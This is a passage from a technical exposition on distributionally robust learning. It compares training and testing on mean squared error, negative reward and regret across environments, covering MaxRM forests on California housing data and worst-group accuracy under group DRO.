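A mismatch can also reverse a ranking on real data. In *The Importance of the Loss Function in Option Valuation*, Christoffersen and Jacobs (2003) studied a simple method for pricing stock-index options. The method fits a curve to the options' implied volatilities, the values at which the Black-Scholes formula reproduces market prices, and then converts the curve back into prices. Researchers usually fit the curve by minimising errors in volatility but judge the result by its errors in dollars. Christoffersen and Jacobs fitted it both ways, minimising volatility errors or dollar errors, for each day of S&P 500 options data from 1988 to 1991. They compared the method with Heston's model, which derives prices from assumptions about how the index and its volatility move.

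| Root mean squared error in dollars | Simple model, fitted to volatilities | Heston's model, fitted to dollar prices | Simple model, fitted to dollar prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.664 | 0.384 | 0.292 |
| One day ahead | 0.841 | 0.573 | 0.486 |
| Five days ahead | 1.012 | 0.817 | 0.681 |

When both models minimise the error that the test measures, the simple one prices options better at every horizon, although the first two columns alone would suggest that Heston's model is better. Christoffersen and Jacobs conclude that earlier papers had used an unnecessarily weak benchmark, and that models in a comparison should all minimise the same loss. They do not conclude that the simple model is the better theory, since it is only a curve fit. *Loss Functions in Option Valuation* later confirmed their results using options on the German DAX index.

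### Why a test on the training environments covers every mixture

For a robust learner, the matching criterion is the maximum risk across the training environments. Testing those environments is enough to cover every mixture of them, because no mixture can have a higher risk than the worst environment. For example, a model trained on five hospitals might later serve a population that mixes their patients in any proportions, but its risk there can't exceed its highest risk at any one of the five. This bound was already known for mean squared error and negative reward, and Freni and colleagues prove it for regret as well.

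Suppose a fresh patient comes from environment $k$ with probability $q_k$. The mean squared error in this mixture is

$$\mathbb E_q\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big]=\sum_k q_k\,\mathbb E_k\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big],$$

and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The negative reward also subtracts $\mathbb E_q[Y^2]$, which is a weighted average with the same weights, so the same argument applies.

Regret needs one more step, because the lowest reachable error changes with the mixture. It satisfies

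$$\inf_{g\in\mathcal F}\sum_k q_k\,\mathbb E_k\big[(Y-g(X))^2\big]\;\ge\;\sum_k q_k\inf_{g\in\mathcal F}\mathbb E_k\big[(Y-g(X))^2\big].$$

The left-hand side uses one predictor for all the environments, while the right-hand side uses the best predictor for each, so the left is at least as large as the right. Regret in the mixture subtracts the left-hand side, and the weighted average of the environments' regrets subtracts the right. The regret in the mixture is therefore at most that average, which is at most the largest regret in any of the environments. In mathematical terms, regret is a convex function of the weights.

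For all three risks, then, no mixture is worse than the worst environment. Each environment is also a mixture itself, with all the weight on one source, so the two maxima are equal:

$$\max_q R_q(f)=\max_k R_k(f).$$

This holds for every predictor $f$ in the class, however it was trained, so it also applies to the rival methods in a test. The environments may differ in their inputs and their noise.

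As an example, take the two hospitals from the magging example, where the outcome rises by 1 and by 3 per unit of input, and set the noise variance to 1 in both. A predictor with slope 1.5 has the following risks:

| Share of patients from Hospital 2 | Mean squared error | Negative reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 1.75 | −2.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.25 | −3.75 | 0.25 |
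| 75% | 2.75 | −5.25 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 3.25 | −6.75 | 2.25 |

The mean squared error and the negative reward change linearly with Hospital 2's share, $q$. Regret is $(2q-0.5)^2$, which reaches zero at 25% because 1.5 is the best slope for that mixture. Each risk is highest when the mixture contains only one hospital, which is Hospital 1 for the negative reward and Hospital 2 for the other two risks.

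The proof for mean squared error only uses the fact that a risk is an expected loss, so it also works for a classifier's error rate. It doesn't work for correlations, such as those in PovertyMap. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth can be high in both urban and rural areas but low or even negative in a mixture of the two, if the model predicts lower wealth on average for the richer group.

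### When the new environment is not a mixture

In the half-and-half mixture, some patients have slope 1 and others slope 3. If every patient in a third hospital has slope 2, the average outcome for a given input is the same as in the mixture. But this hospital is not a mixture of the first two, and the theorem above doesn't cover it.

Wang and colleagues extended the guarantee for the reward to environments of this kind, and Freni and colleagues worked out what happens with the other two risks. Both results assume that the inputs have the same distribution everywhere. Let the new environment's mean function be a weighted average of the training ones, $\sum_k q_k f^k$, and let its noise variance be $\sigma^2$. Then

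$$R^{\mathrm{NRW}}(f)=\mathbb E[f(X)^2]-2\sum_k q_k\,\mathbb E[f(X)f^k(X)],$$

$$R^{\mathrm{Reg}}(f)=\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_k q_k f^k(X)-f(X)\Big)^2\Big],\qquad R^{\mathrm{MSE}}(f)=R^{\mathrm{Reg}}(f)+\sigma^2 .$$

The negative reward is linear in the weights and the regret is convex, so both are again largest at one of the training environments. Neither depends on the noise. The formula for regret holds only if the model class contains the averaged mean functions. Otherwise, the lowest reachable error would be higher than $\sigma^2$. A forest meets this condition only approximately when the mean functions are smooth, because its predictions are piecewise constant.

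Mean squared error includes the noise variance, so its guarantee holds if that variance is the same everywhere but can fail if it differs. The predictor with slope 1.5 has a maximum mean squared error of 3.25 in the two hospitals. In a new hospital with slope 3 and noise variance 5, its error would be 7.25, but its regret would still be 2.25 and its negative reward −6.75, as in Hospital 2. Using a maximum mean squared error as a limit for new hospitals therefore requires an assumption about their noise. If the inputs change as well, the guarantees no longer hold for any of the three risks, and only tests in new environments can show how much worse the errors get.

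### Four places where training and testing can disagree

The most visible disagreement is between average error and maximum error across environments. In the bent-line simulation, the post-hoc MaxRM forest has a higher pooled error than the ordinary forest, but it was not trained to minimise pooled error.

The training loss can also differ from the test metric. *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment* (2019) introduced the term "loss-metric mismatch" for this. The mismatch can be hard to avoid, because gradient-based training needs a smooth loss and many metrics, such as accuracy, are not smooth. The paper's method adjusts the loss throughout training to improve the metric on validation data. The mismatch is easier to avoid with the three regression risks, because a MaxRM forest can minimise whichever one the test will use.

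A test can also cover a different set of environments from the training objective. If we drop environment 1 from the bent-line simulation, the predictor with the lowest average risk has a maximum risk of 9.73, against 16.58 for the predictor built to minimise the maximum over all three. The robust predictor was built to protect against an environment that the test now omits. This may be a fair criticism if environment 1 will never occur in practice, but then the training objective should not have included it either. Wang and colleagues note that protection against every possible mixture can make a model too cautious, and they let the analyst restrict the mixtures to those near a prior guess. The test should then use the same restriction. If Hospital 2's share is certain to stay between 25% and 75%, the relevant maximum in the table above is 2.75, not 3.25.

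Finally, the rule for selecting a model can undo a match between the training objective and the test criterion. A researcher may train for the maximum risk and test on it, but choose the stopping time by average validation error. The chosen model can then have a higher maximum risk than another version from the same training run. *Value-Monotonicity Matters* (2026), a paper on survival prediction, measures this kind of problem by the rank correlation between the loss and the metric during training, and by how much worse the metric is when the model is selected by the loss instead of the metric. Both would be easy to compute for a robust learner from its average and maximum validation errors at each saved step.

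### Is a matched test circular?

Freni and colleagues use maximum risk to test a method that minimises maximum risk. They point out that, in the population, no competing method can achieve a lower maximum risk, so it is reasonable to ask what the test can add.

The theorem is about the exact minimiser of the true maximum risk, but a real forest only approximates it, using limited data and a numerical solver. Freni and colleagues also configured the rival methods, magging and group DRO, to minimise the maximum of whichever risk the test used, and repeated the comparison for mean squared error, negative reward and regret. Their group DRO network came last on all three, so training on the test's own criterion doesn't ensure a good score. The MaxRM forest didn't always do best either. When every environment had the same inputs, it improved on the ordinary forest's maximum negative reward and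 maximum regret only if there were at least five environments.

When the test uses the risk that training minimised, it measures how well each method optimises and how well it learns from limited data. In the bent-line simulation, Freni and colleagues replaced the post-hoc forest's standard solver with one that updates the leaf values in small blocks, and the maximum error rose from 16.75 to 17.36. The objective was identical, so the difference comes from the optimisation. They also tried choosing the trees' weights, as well as the leaf values, to minimise the maximum risk, which raised the global forest's maximum error from 16.54 to 17.24. They attribute this increase to setting aside data for choosing the weights, which left only 70% for growing the trees.

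Theory can bound part of the learning error. Take a single tree with fixed cuts, and let $M(\theta)$ be its true maximum risk with leaf values $\theta$ and $\hat M(\theta)$ the estimate from the training data. If $\hat\theta$ minimises $\hat M$ and $\theta_0$ minimises $M$, then

$$M(\hat\theta)-M(\theta_0)=\big[M(\hat\theta)-\hat M(\hat\theta)\big]+\big[\hat M(\hat\theta)-\hat M(\theta_0)\big]+\big[\hat M(\theta_0)-M(\theta_0)\big].$$

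The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat\theta$ minimises $\hat M$. The excess is therefore at most twice the largest gap between $\hat M$ and $M$ over all leaf values. Freni and colleagues prove that this gap shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, as long as outcomes and leaf values are bounded and every environment keeps a fixed share of the data. For a tree with $T$ leaves, their bound on the expected gap in an environment with $n_e$ observations is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{T/n_e}$, so it is largest for large trees and small environments. The result doesn't cover the choice of cuts or a solver that stops too early, so those need simulations.

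The ordinary forest minimises the pooled error, so its high maximum error is not evidence that it does this badly. It is still the right baseline for measuring how much changing the objective helps, because it is the same kind of model as the MaxRM forest but trained with a different objective.

This answers the objection that the test is circular, but it doesn't show that the worst case is the right goal, because a method could score best on a test that matches its training objective even if nobody needs what that objective measures.

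### Letting the intended use decide

The analyst should therefore choose a criterion that fits the intended use, then choose the training to suit that criterion. If a hospital network has promised every hospital an error below some limit, the criterion is the maximum mean squared error, including the noise. If the network wants to know where a better model would help most, regret is more informative. If good results at one hospital can make up for bad results at another, the criterion is the average. Christoffersen and Jacobs likewise recommend choosing the loss to fit the option model's purpose, such as hedging or speculation. Gneiting asks evaluators either to announce the score in advance or to name the quantity they want, such as the mean, and use a score that suits it. Designers of robust learning benchmarks could do the same by publishing the risk, the set of environments and the method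 for summarising results across them before anyone trains a model.

Training on the chosen criterion is a sensible default, but it isn't always best. Christoffersen and Jacobs call it a rule of thumb because no general theorem guarantees that it gives the lowest error on new data. In their results, the curve fitted to dollar prices was slightly better at predicting volatilities 20 days ahead than the curve fitted to volatilities. *Parameter Estimation with Out-of-Sample Objective* (Dumitrescu and Hansen, 2012) explains how this can happen. Minimising the test criterion usually leads to the ideal parameters as the data grow, but maximum likelihood can get much closer to them with the same data. A later version, *How should parameter estimation be tailored to the objective?* (Hansen and Dumitrescu, 2022), shows that the most efficient estimator combines a likelihood with the criterion. For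 robust learning, this means that ERM could have the lower maximum risk when some environments are very small, and it would then be the better choice for a user who cares about the maximum. The case for matching is therefore stronger when we judge whether a method achieved its objective than when we decide how to train.

Reporting several criteria is better when a model has users with different needs, or when its use isn't settled yet. It also helps when people could disagree about which risk to use, as Agarwal and Zhang's examples in favour of both maximum regret and maximum risk illustrate. Researchers can follow Christoffersen and Jacobs, who fitted their simple model to each of three losses and tested every fit on all three. The results where the training and test losses match allow a fair comparison between methods, and the others show how much worse a model does when it is trained for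 the wrong purpose. Researchers should still name a main criterion in advance, because otherwise they can emphasise whichever one favours their method.

Sometimes retraining is impossible, for example when a hospital buys a finished model. The hospital should still test it on the criterion that matters to its patients. A poor score is a good reason not to use the model there, whatever its developers trained it to minimise.

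## Training on one regression risk and testing on another

Mean squared error, negative reward and regret can each favour a different predictor when the test compares predictors by their maximum risk across environments. Much of the difference comes from noise.

### How unequal noise separates the risks

Take the two hospitals from earlier, where the outcome rises by 1 and by 3 per unit of an input with mean zero and variance one. Let the noise variance be 1 in Hospital 2 and $1+d$ in Hospital 1. A predictor with slope $\beta$ has mean squared errors

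$$(\beta-1)^2+1+d\quad\text{(Hospital 1)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad(\beta-3)^2+1\quad\text{(Hospital 2)}.$$

The larger of the two errors is smallest where they are equal, at $\beta=2-d/4$, as long as $d$ is at most 4. When $d$ is greater than 4, Hospital 1 has the higher error even at its own best slope of 1, so training on the maximum error returns that slope.

| Extra noise in Hospital 1 ($d$) | Slope with lowest maximum squared error | Its maximum squared error | Its maximum regret | Maximum squared error of slope 2 |
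|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 2.56 | 1.56 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Regret subtracts each hospital's noise, so slope 2 has the lowest maximum regret, 1, in every row. In the last row, choosing slope 1 instead lowers the error in Hospital 1 from 6 to 5 but raises it in Hospital 2 from 2 to 5, which is a poor trade unless only the worst error matters.

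Wang and colleagues derive the general result for two sources and a shared input distribution. The predictor with the lowest maximum squared error is a weighted average of the two true functions, and the weight on the first is

$$q_1=\frac12+\frac{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2}{2\,\mathbb E\big[(f^1(X)-f^2(X))^2\big]},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. (Their printed corollary lacks the 2 in the denominator, but their more general proposition implies it.) With more than two environments, Freni and colleagues give a condition under which the noisiest one takes over completely. Its noise variance must be at least as large as any other environment's noise variance plus the mean squared distance between the two true functions.

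### A case for regret and a case against it

Agarwal and Zhang illustrate the effect of noise with a small problem. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as a single estimate for both, under squared error.

| Estimate | Risk, constant | Risk, coin | Maximum risk | Regret, constant | Regret, coin | Maximum regret |
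|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

The estimate 0.6 has the lower maximum risk, and 0.3 has the lower maximum regret. The coin's risk includes 0.25 of noise that no estimate can remove. Choosing 0.6 instead of 0.3 lowers the risk on the coin by 0.03 and raises it on the constant by 0.21.

The result also holds if any number is allowed, not just the two candidates. The maximum risk is then lowest at 0.5, the coin's mean, because the noise gap of 0.25 exceeds the squared distance between the two means, which is 0.16. The maximum regret is lowest at 0.3, halfway between the means.

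Their other example, which has two distributions and three predictors, favours maximum risk. The risks below are theirs, with 0.01 in place of their arbitrary small number.

| Predictor | Risk, first | Risk, second | Maximum risk | Regret, first | Regret, second | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $f_2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $f_3$ | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |

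Minimising maximum regret yields $f_2$, while minimising maximum risk yields $f_3$. Agarwal and Zhang call $f_3$ arguably the right choice because it is almost as good as $f_2$ on the first distribution and has less than half the risk on the second.

The cause is $f_1$. Its risk of 1 on the second distribution rules it out under either objective, but its perfect score on the first sets the baseline for regret there. If we remove $f_1$ from the class, $f_2$ has regrets of 0 and 0.5 and $f_3$ has regrets of 0.01 and 0, so minimising maximum regret now yields $f_3$. The regret ranking of two predictors can therefore depend on a third that neither objective would select. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that such cases can arise in practice when the best predictors vary greatly between distributions, possibly because of overfitting. For example, a very flexible model fitted to data from one small hospital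 could easily have the same effect as $f_1$.

### Why negative reward pulls predictions towards zero

Always predicting zero has a negative reward of exactly 0 in every environment, and a predictor has to beat that everywhere to have a maximum below 0. Suppose the inputs have the same distribution in every environment, and take a predictor $c\,g$ with a fixed shape $g$ and an adjustable scale $c$. Its negative reward in environment $e$ is

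$$c^2\,\mathbb E[g(X)^2]-2c\,\mathbb E[g(X)f^e(X)].$$

For positive $c$, this is largest in the environment where $g$ is least related to the true function. If $g$ is positively related to the outcome everywhere, the best scale is therefore

$$c=\min_e\frac{\mathbb E[g(X)f^e(X)]}{\mathbb E[g(X)^2]},$$

so the environment with the weakest relation sets the scale for all of them. If the relation is positive in some environments and negative in others, the best scale is zero.

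Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, the solution is whichever weighted average of the true functions has the smallest mean square, which is what magging estimates. Each true function is itself one of these averages, so the solution's mean square can't exceed that of any true function. Its predictions are therefore typically at least as close to zero as the true average outcomes in every environment.

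This caution makes the predictor do much worse when the test uses squared error. In the two hospitals with equal noise of 1, training on negative reward gives slope 1, which has a maximum squared error of 5, compared with 2 for slope 2. Training on squared error and testing on negative reward also works badly. Slope 2 has the lowest maximum squared error, but its negative reward in Hospital 1 is 0, so it does no better there than always predicting zero.

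Negative reward also requires zero to be a sensible default prediction. Adding 10 to every outcome doesn't change the problem for squared error or regret, because the predictions can shift by 10 too. But it does change the negative-reward solution if average outcomes differ between environments. Analysts should therefore centre the outcome first or use an extension by Wang and colleagues, which replaces zero with any fixed benchmark function and shrinks the predictions towards it.

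### The baseline that regret needs

Regret avoids both problems but requires an estimated baseline for every environment. Freni and colleagues describe fitting a separate regression tree to each environment and subtracting the tree's mean squared error on its training data. This error is usually too low, especially when the environment is small or the tree is deep.

Regret protects against unequal noise only as far as the analyst can estimate that noise, because an error in the baseline has the same effect as noise. If the baseline for Hospital 1 is too low by 1, training treats that hospital as if it had one extra unit of noise. The learned slope is then 1.75 instead of 2, and the true maximum regret is 1.56 instead of 1.

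When the baseline is good, however, regret is easier to estimate from a test set than squared error, because it is a difference between two losses on the same cases and much of the noise cancels. Suppose the noise variance in Hospital 1 is 5 and everything is normally distributed. For a predictor with slope 2, the squared error on a single patient has a standard deviation of 8.5, while the difference between that error and the true line's squared error has a standard deviation of 4.7. Agarwal and Zhang prove that regret has a related advantage in training. With squared loss and a convex class of predictors, their guarantee for maximum regret tightens in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. Training on maximum risk can't in general approach the lowest maximum risk faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

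The computing cost is another drawback. It grows linearly with the number of distributions in Agarwal and Zhang's method, and they asked whether anyone could do better. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, made some progress by learning the baselines during training. Let $h$ be the model and $f$ a correction that one could add to it. The reduction in squared error from adding the correction in environment $e$ is

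$$\mathbb E_e\big[(Y-h(X))^2\big]-\mathbb E_e\big[(Y-h(X)-f(X))^2\big]=\mathbb E_e\big[2(Y-h(X))f(X)-f(X)^2\big].$$

The noise variance appears in both terms on the left and cancels. If the corrections can turn $h$ into any other model in the class, the largest possible reduction equals the regret. Training therefore looks for the $h$ that leaves the least room for improvement in any environment, while a second model is trained to find the best corrections.

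Hastings and colleagues tested the idea on simulated groups. Half followed the curve $x^2$ with a noise variance between 1 and 2, and half followed $x^2+1$ with a noise variance below 0.1. Group DRO moved towards the noisier curve, while both regret methods settled about halfway between the two. This agrees with the formula for two sources, since the average difference in noise variance, 1.45, is larger than the squared distance between the curves, which is 1.

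They also trained neural networks on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, with four groups defined by hair colour and sex. This is a classification task, so the regrets are shortfalls in accuracy, measured in percentage points.

| Method | Worst regret, standard data | Worst regret, noisy data | Running time, standard data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 10.0 | 28.9 | 4 h 49 min |
| Minimax regret with separate baselines | 10.0 | 10.0 | 12 h 30 min |
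| Moment method | 13.3 | 10.0 | 7 h 28 min |

Separate baselines account for about seven and a half hours of the second method's time. The moment method is faster because it avoids them, but its worst regret is higher on the standard data, and its average accuracy is about three points lower on both versions. The table has no error bars.

*Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) addresses environments with very different sample sizes. Its bound on the regret in each environment depends mainly on that environment's own sample size, so a hospital with little data doesn't loosen the guarantee for hospitals with more. The bound's remainder term is small when a single model does well in every environment.

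In recent work, Nietert and Kuhn study linear regression where the future distribution can be anything close to the training distribution. When there are only one or a few outcomes to predict, minimising the worst-case risk also gives a regret within a constant factor of the best possible. When there are many outcomes, its regret can exceed the best possible by a factor that grows with the dimensions. These results are less alarming than the examples above, but noise can also vary less within a single small neighbourhood of distributions than across different hospitals.

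Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, study how to compress many variables into a few dimensions that work for every environment. They recommend training on regret when noise levels differ, even if the goal is a low reconstruction error. This is consistent with the advice to train on the test criterion, because the error they want to reduce is the error on the clean signal. If that signal has only as many dimensions as the compressed version, minimising maximum regret on noisy data is the same as minimising maximum reconstruction error on clean data. A similar case in regression would be a hospital that recorded its training data with a poor measuring device and has since replaced it. The old noise won't occur again, so regret on the old data matches the future squared error better than the old squared error does.

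### House values in 25 counties

Freni and colleagues compared all three risks on the California housing dataset, which comes from the 1990 US census. It covers 20,640 small areas called block groups, each with a median house value and six inputs: median income, median house age, average numbers of rooms and bedrooms, population and household size. Each county is an environment. The researchers divided the 25 largest counties into five folds of neighbouring counties, trained every method on 20 counties and tested it on the other five. They scored each method by its largest mean squared error among those five, whichever risk it had minimised in training.

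| Method and training risk | Fold I | Fold II | Fold III | Fold IV | Fold V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxRM forest, squared error | 1.180 | 0.653 | 0.586 | 0.758 | 0.490 |
| MaxRM forest, negative reward | 2.295 | 0.485 | 1.683 | 1.004 | 1.063 |
| MaxRM forest, regret | 1.452 | 0.403 | 0.946 | 0.839 | 0.546 |
| Ordinary forest | 1.269 | 0.525 | 0.765 | 0.785 | 0.508 |
| Magging, squared error | 1.474 | 0.950 | 0.754 | 1.352 | 0.944 |
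| Magging, negative reward | 3.075 | 0.926 | 2.633 | 1.129 | 1.028 |
| Magging, regret | 1.653 | 0.712 | 0.959 | 1.071 | 0.779 |
| Group DRO network | 1.351 | 0.919 | 1.005 | 1.366 | 0.768 |
| Linear regression | 11.978 | 0.605 | 1.226 | 0.962 | 0.714 |

Of the three MaxRM forests, the one trained on the risk used in the test performed best in four of the five folds, and in those folds it also beat every other method. The forest trained on negative reward did badly outside fold II, and Freni and colleagues report that it systematically shrank its predictions towards zero. The forest trained on regret behaved much like the ordinary forest but was slightly to moderately worse in the same four folds.

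In fold II the forest trained on squared error has the highest error of the three, higher even than the ordinary forest's. The one trained on regret has the lowest error of all nine methods, and the one trained on negative reward has the second lowest. Freni and colleagues point out that the counties in this fold have relatively small errors, so counties like them have little influence on a maximum. They also trained forests on one county at a time and tested them on each of the others. Marin, San Francisco and San Mateo were hard to predict whatever the training county. A forest fitted mainly to hard counties like these may well do worse in easy ones.

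Unequal noise probably doesn't explain the whole table. In the same county-by-county comparison, forests tested on the county they were trained on had fairly similar errors, which suggests that noise levels don't differ enormously. If noise levels were equal, squared error and regret would have the same ideal solution. Errors in the estimated baselines could partly explain why the two forests differ so much, though moderate differences in noise could also matter.

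The evidence for matching is weaker than four wins out of five suggests. If the three forests had equal chances in every fold and the folds were independent, a given forest would win at least four folds about 5% of the time. But the folds aren't independent, because any two training sets share 15 of their 20 counties. With magging, the version trained on squared error won only two folds, and the version trained on regret won the other three.

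Theory doesn't guarantee that the forest trained on squared error would win either. The test uses the same risk as its training but different environments. The guarantee for maximum risk covers mixtures of the 20 training counties, and a held-out county is generally not such a mixture. The study also tests matching in only one direction. Testing whether the regret forest is better at its own task would require its maximum regret in the held-out counties, and therefore a baseline for each of them.

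### How strong is the evidence against the ordinary forest?

The MaxRM forest trained on squared error has a lower maximum error than the ordinary forest in four folds, by 0.089, 0.179, 0.027 and 0.018. In fold II, its maximum error is higher by 0.128. Freni and colleagues used permutation tests with a Bonferroni correction and found three of the four improvements significant. At least one of the two smallest improvements must therefore be significant, so statistical significance here does not imply a large improvement.

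A permutation test swaps the two methods' results at random to see how large a difference could arise by chance. If it swaps predictions for single block groups, it treats neighbouring block groups as independent. Their house values tend to be similar, so the p-values would be too small. Either way, the test compares two particular forests on five particular counties, and a Bonferroni correction accounts for the number of tests but not for the small number of counties.

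Freni and colleagues also drew 200 random test sets of five counties. The MaxRM forest had the lower maximum error in 126 of them, and a binomial test gave a p-value of 0.0001. That value is consistent with a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.0003.

Whether that p-value is right depends on the claim. There are 53,130 ways to choose five counties out of 25, and the 200 draws are a random sample of them. The MaxRM forest wins in an estimated 63% of all possible test sets, with a margin of about 7 percentage points, so it almost certainly wins in more than half.

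The draws are not independent evidence about counties in general, because their counties overlap. Two random test sets share at least one county 71% of the time, and two training sets share 16 of their 20 counties on average. An average correlation of just 0.02 among the 200 results would raise the one-sided p-value from 0.0001 to about 0.05.

A few hard counties could also decide many of the draws. About half of all possible test sets contain Marin, San Francisco or San Mateo. If these three always had the highest errors when present, a forest that did better in just these counties would win about 101 draws and need only 25 of the other 99 to reach 126. The published results don't show whether this happened. A list of both forests' errors in each held-out county would show this, and it would be more informative than another 200 draws.

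The study is reasonable evidence that the MaxRM forest can help in the worst of several new counties, at least in this dataset, but much weaker evidence about how often the forest would help elsewhere.

### Which risk for which question

| Practical question | Risk to use | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| How large an error will people in the worst-served environment face? | Maximum mean squared error | One noisy environment can determine the whole fit |
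| How much accuracy does an environment lose by sharing one model with the others? | Maximum regret | Each baseline is an estimate, and a very flexible one can distort the choice |
| Is the model better than a fixed default prediction everywhere? | Maximum negative reward | The default must be sensible, and the predictions will be cautious |
| How close are the predictions to the true average outcome when some training data are much noisier? | Maximum regret | The model class must be able to approximate the true average |

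Estimating the lowest reachable error in each environment helps the analyst choose between squared error and regret. If the estimates are about equal, the two risks lead to nearly the same predictor, and squared error is simpler. If one environment's estimate is far above the rest, the analyst should train a predictor on each risk and compare their errors in every environment. The comparison shows how much accuracy would be lost in the other environments for a small improvement in the noisy one.

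## Classifiers: training loss, model selection and reported metric

A regression model can minimise the same squared error that the test reports, but a classifier usually can't maximise accuracy directly, because accuracy changes only when a predicted label changes. People therefore train classifiers on a smooth substitute, called a *surrogate loss*, and report accuracy. The most common surrogate is the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label.

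The group with the highest cross-entropy need not be the one with the lowest accuracy. Take an invented classifier with two labels and two groups:

| Group | Correct cases | Wrong cases | Accuracy | Mean cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, with $p=0.95$ | 10%, with $p=0.01$ | 90% | 0.507 |
| B | 80%, with $p=0.70$ | 20%, with $p=0.40$ | 80% | 0.469 |

Group A has the higher loss because the classifier is very confident in its few mistakes there, so group DRO would concentrate on A. If training raised $p$ from 0.01 to 0.05 on A's misclassified examples, the maximum loss would fall from 0.507 to 0.469, but no predicted label would change and worst-group accuracy would stay at 80%.

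Cross-entropy still bounds the error rate. With two labels, a wrong prediction means that $p$ is at most $1/2$, so its loss is at least $\log 2\approx0.693$. A group's error rate is therefore at most its cross-entropy divided by 0.693, and a maximum loss near zero guarantees a maximum error near zero. At the losses in the table, however, the bound guarantees only that no group's error exceeds 73%.

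### When robust training returns the ordinary classifier

Group DRO grew out of a negative result about this mismatch. Hu, Niu and colleagues studied a robust objective without groups in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016, final version 2018). An imaginary adversary gives each case a weight $r$, and the learner minimises the loss under the worst weights. The weights must average one and satisfy $\mathbb E[f(r)]\le\delta$, where $f$ is convex with $f(1)=0$, so $\delta$ limits how far the adversary can move from the training distribution.

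Their first theorem takes the error rate itself as the loss. Every case then has a loss of 0 or 1, and the adversary can only move weight from correct cases to wrong ones. How much it gains depends only on the share of cases that are wrong. For $f(r)=(r-1)^2$, a classifier with error rate $R$ has the adversarial error

$$R+\sqrt{\delta R(1-R)},$$

up to a maximum of 1. With $\delta=0.5$, an error rate of 10% becomes 31% and one of 20% becomes 48%. The ranking of classifiers stays the same, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest adversarial error. Choosing hyperparameters by adversarial error would make no difference either.

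The second theorem covers surrogate losses. It makes the strong assumptions that the true distribution is known, that the learner can use any function, and that $f$ is differentiable. The surrogate must be *classification-calibrated*, meaning that minimising it leads to the most probable label for each input, and must also meet a symmetry condition. Cross-entropy meets both conditions. Robust training then has a solution that predicts the most probable label under the training distribution, as ERM does, and its other solutions can differ from this one only on inputs to which the adversary gives no weight.

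Suppose one label has probability 70% for some input, and the adversary's weights made the other label more probable. The learner would then favour the other label, so the 70% label would have the higher loss. But the adversary gives more weight to higher losses, so it would have raised the 70% label's probability and could not have made the other label more probable.

The third theorem drops most of these assumptions and applies to finite data and to models with a single output, including neural networks. Any solution that robust training converges to is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper surrogate, which reacts more strongly to large losses. Under a mild condition, the steeper surrogate is still classification-calibrated if the original is convex, so training still aims for the best classifier on the training distribution but is more sensitive to outliers. In regression, a steeper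 loss can produce real robustness, because the model is tested on the same loss used in robust training.

These results depend on the adversary's freedom to reweight cases one by one. Hu and colleagues therefore let only the shares of whole categories change, such as classes, subtypes, or times and places of data collection. Suppose a large group holds 90% of cases and a small group holds 10%. One classifier is wrong in 10% of each group, and another in 5% of the large group and 55% of the small one. Both have an overall error of 10%, so the case-by-case adversary raises both to 31%. With the same $\delta=0.5$, an adversary who must reweight whole groups leaves the first at 10% and raises the second to 21%. With no limit on the shares, the second would reach 55%, which is the maximum group risk that group DRO minimises.

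In experiments with linear classifiers over 50 random splits, the grouped method had the lowest error under the worst group shares in 11 of 12 comparisons and trailed ERM by 0.1 points in the other. On the Adult census data, the error under the worst group shares was 30.4% for both ERM and the case-by-case method and 19.1% for the grouped method. The grouped method's ordinary error was higher than ERM's, at 18.7% against 15.3%. When Hu and colleagues scored the methods by cross-entropy instead, each of the three did best on its own objective. The case-by-case method was therefore robust in cross-entropy, as it was trained to be, but this did not carry over to accuracy.

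### When a network fits every training group

Grouping doesn't help if a network fits all its training data, because the average and maximum training losses are then both close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2019 on three datasets with small minority groups:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which 56 show waterbirds on land.
- CelebA, used here to predict hair colour, has 162,770, of which 1,387 show blond men.
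- MultiNLI asks how two sentences are related. Only 1,521 of its 206,175 training pairs combine a negation word with the label "entailment".

With standard settings, ERM and group DRO both reached at least 99% training accuracy in every group. The table shows their test accuracies with those settings, with a strong penalty on large parameters, and with early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. The penalty and early stopping are both kinds of regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly.

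| Dataset and setting | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
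| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
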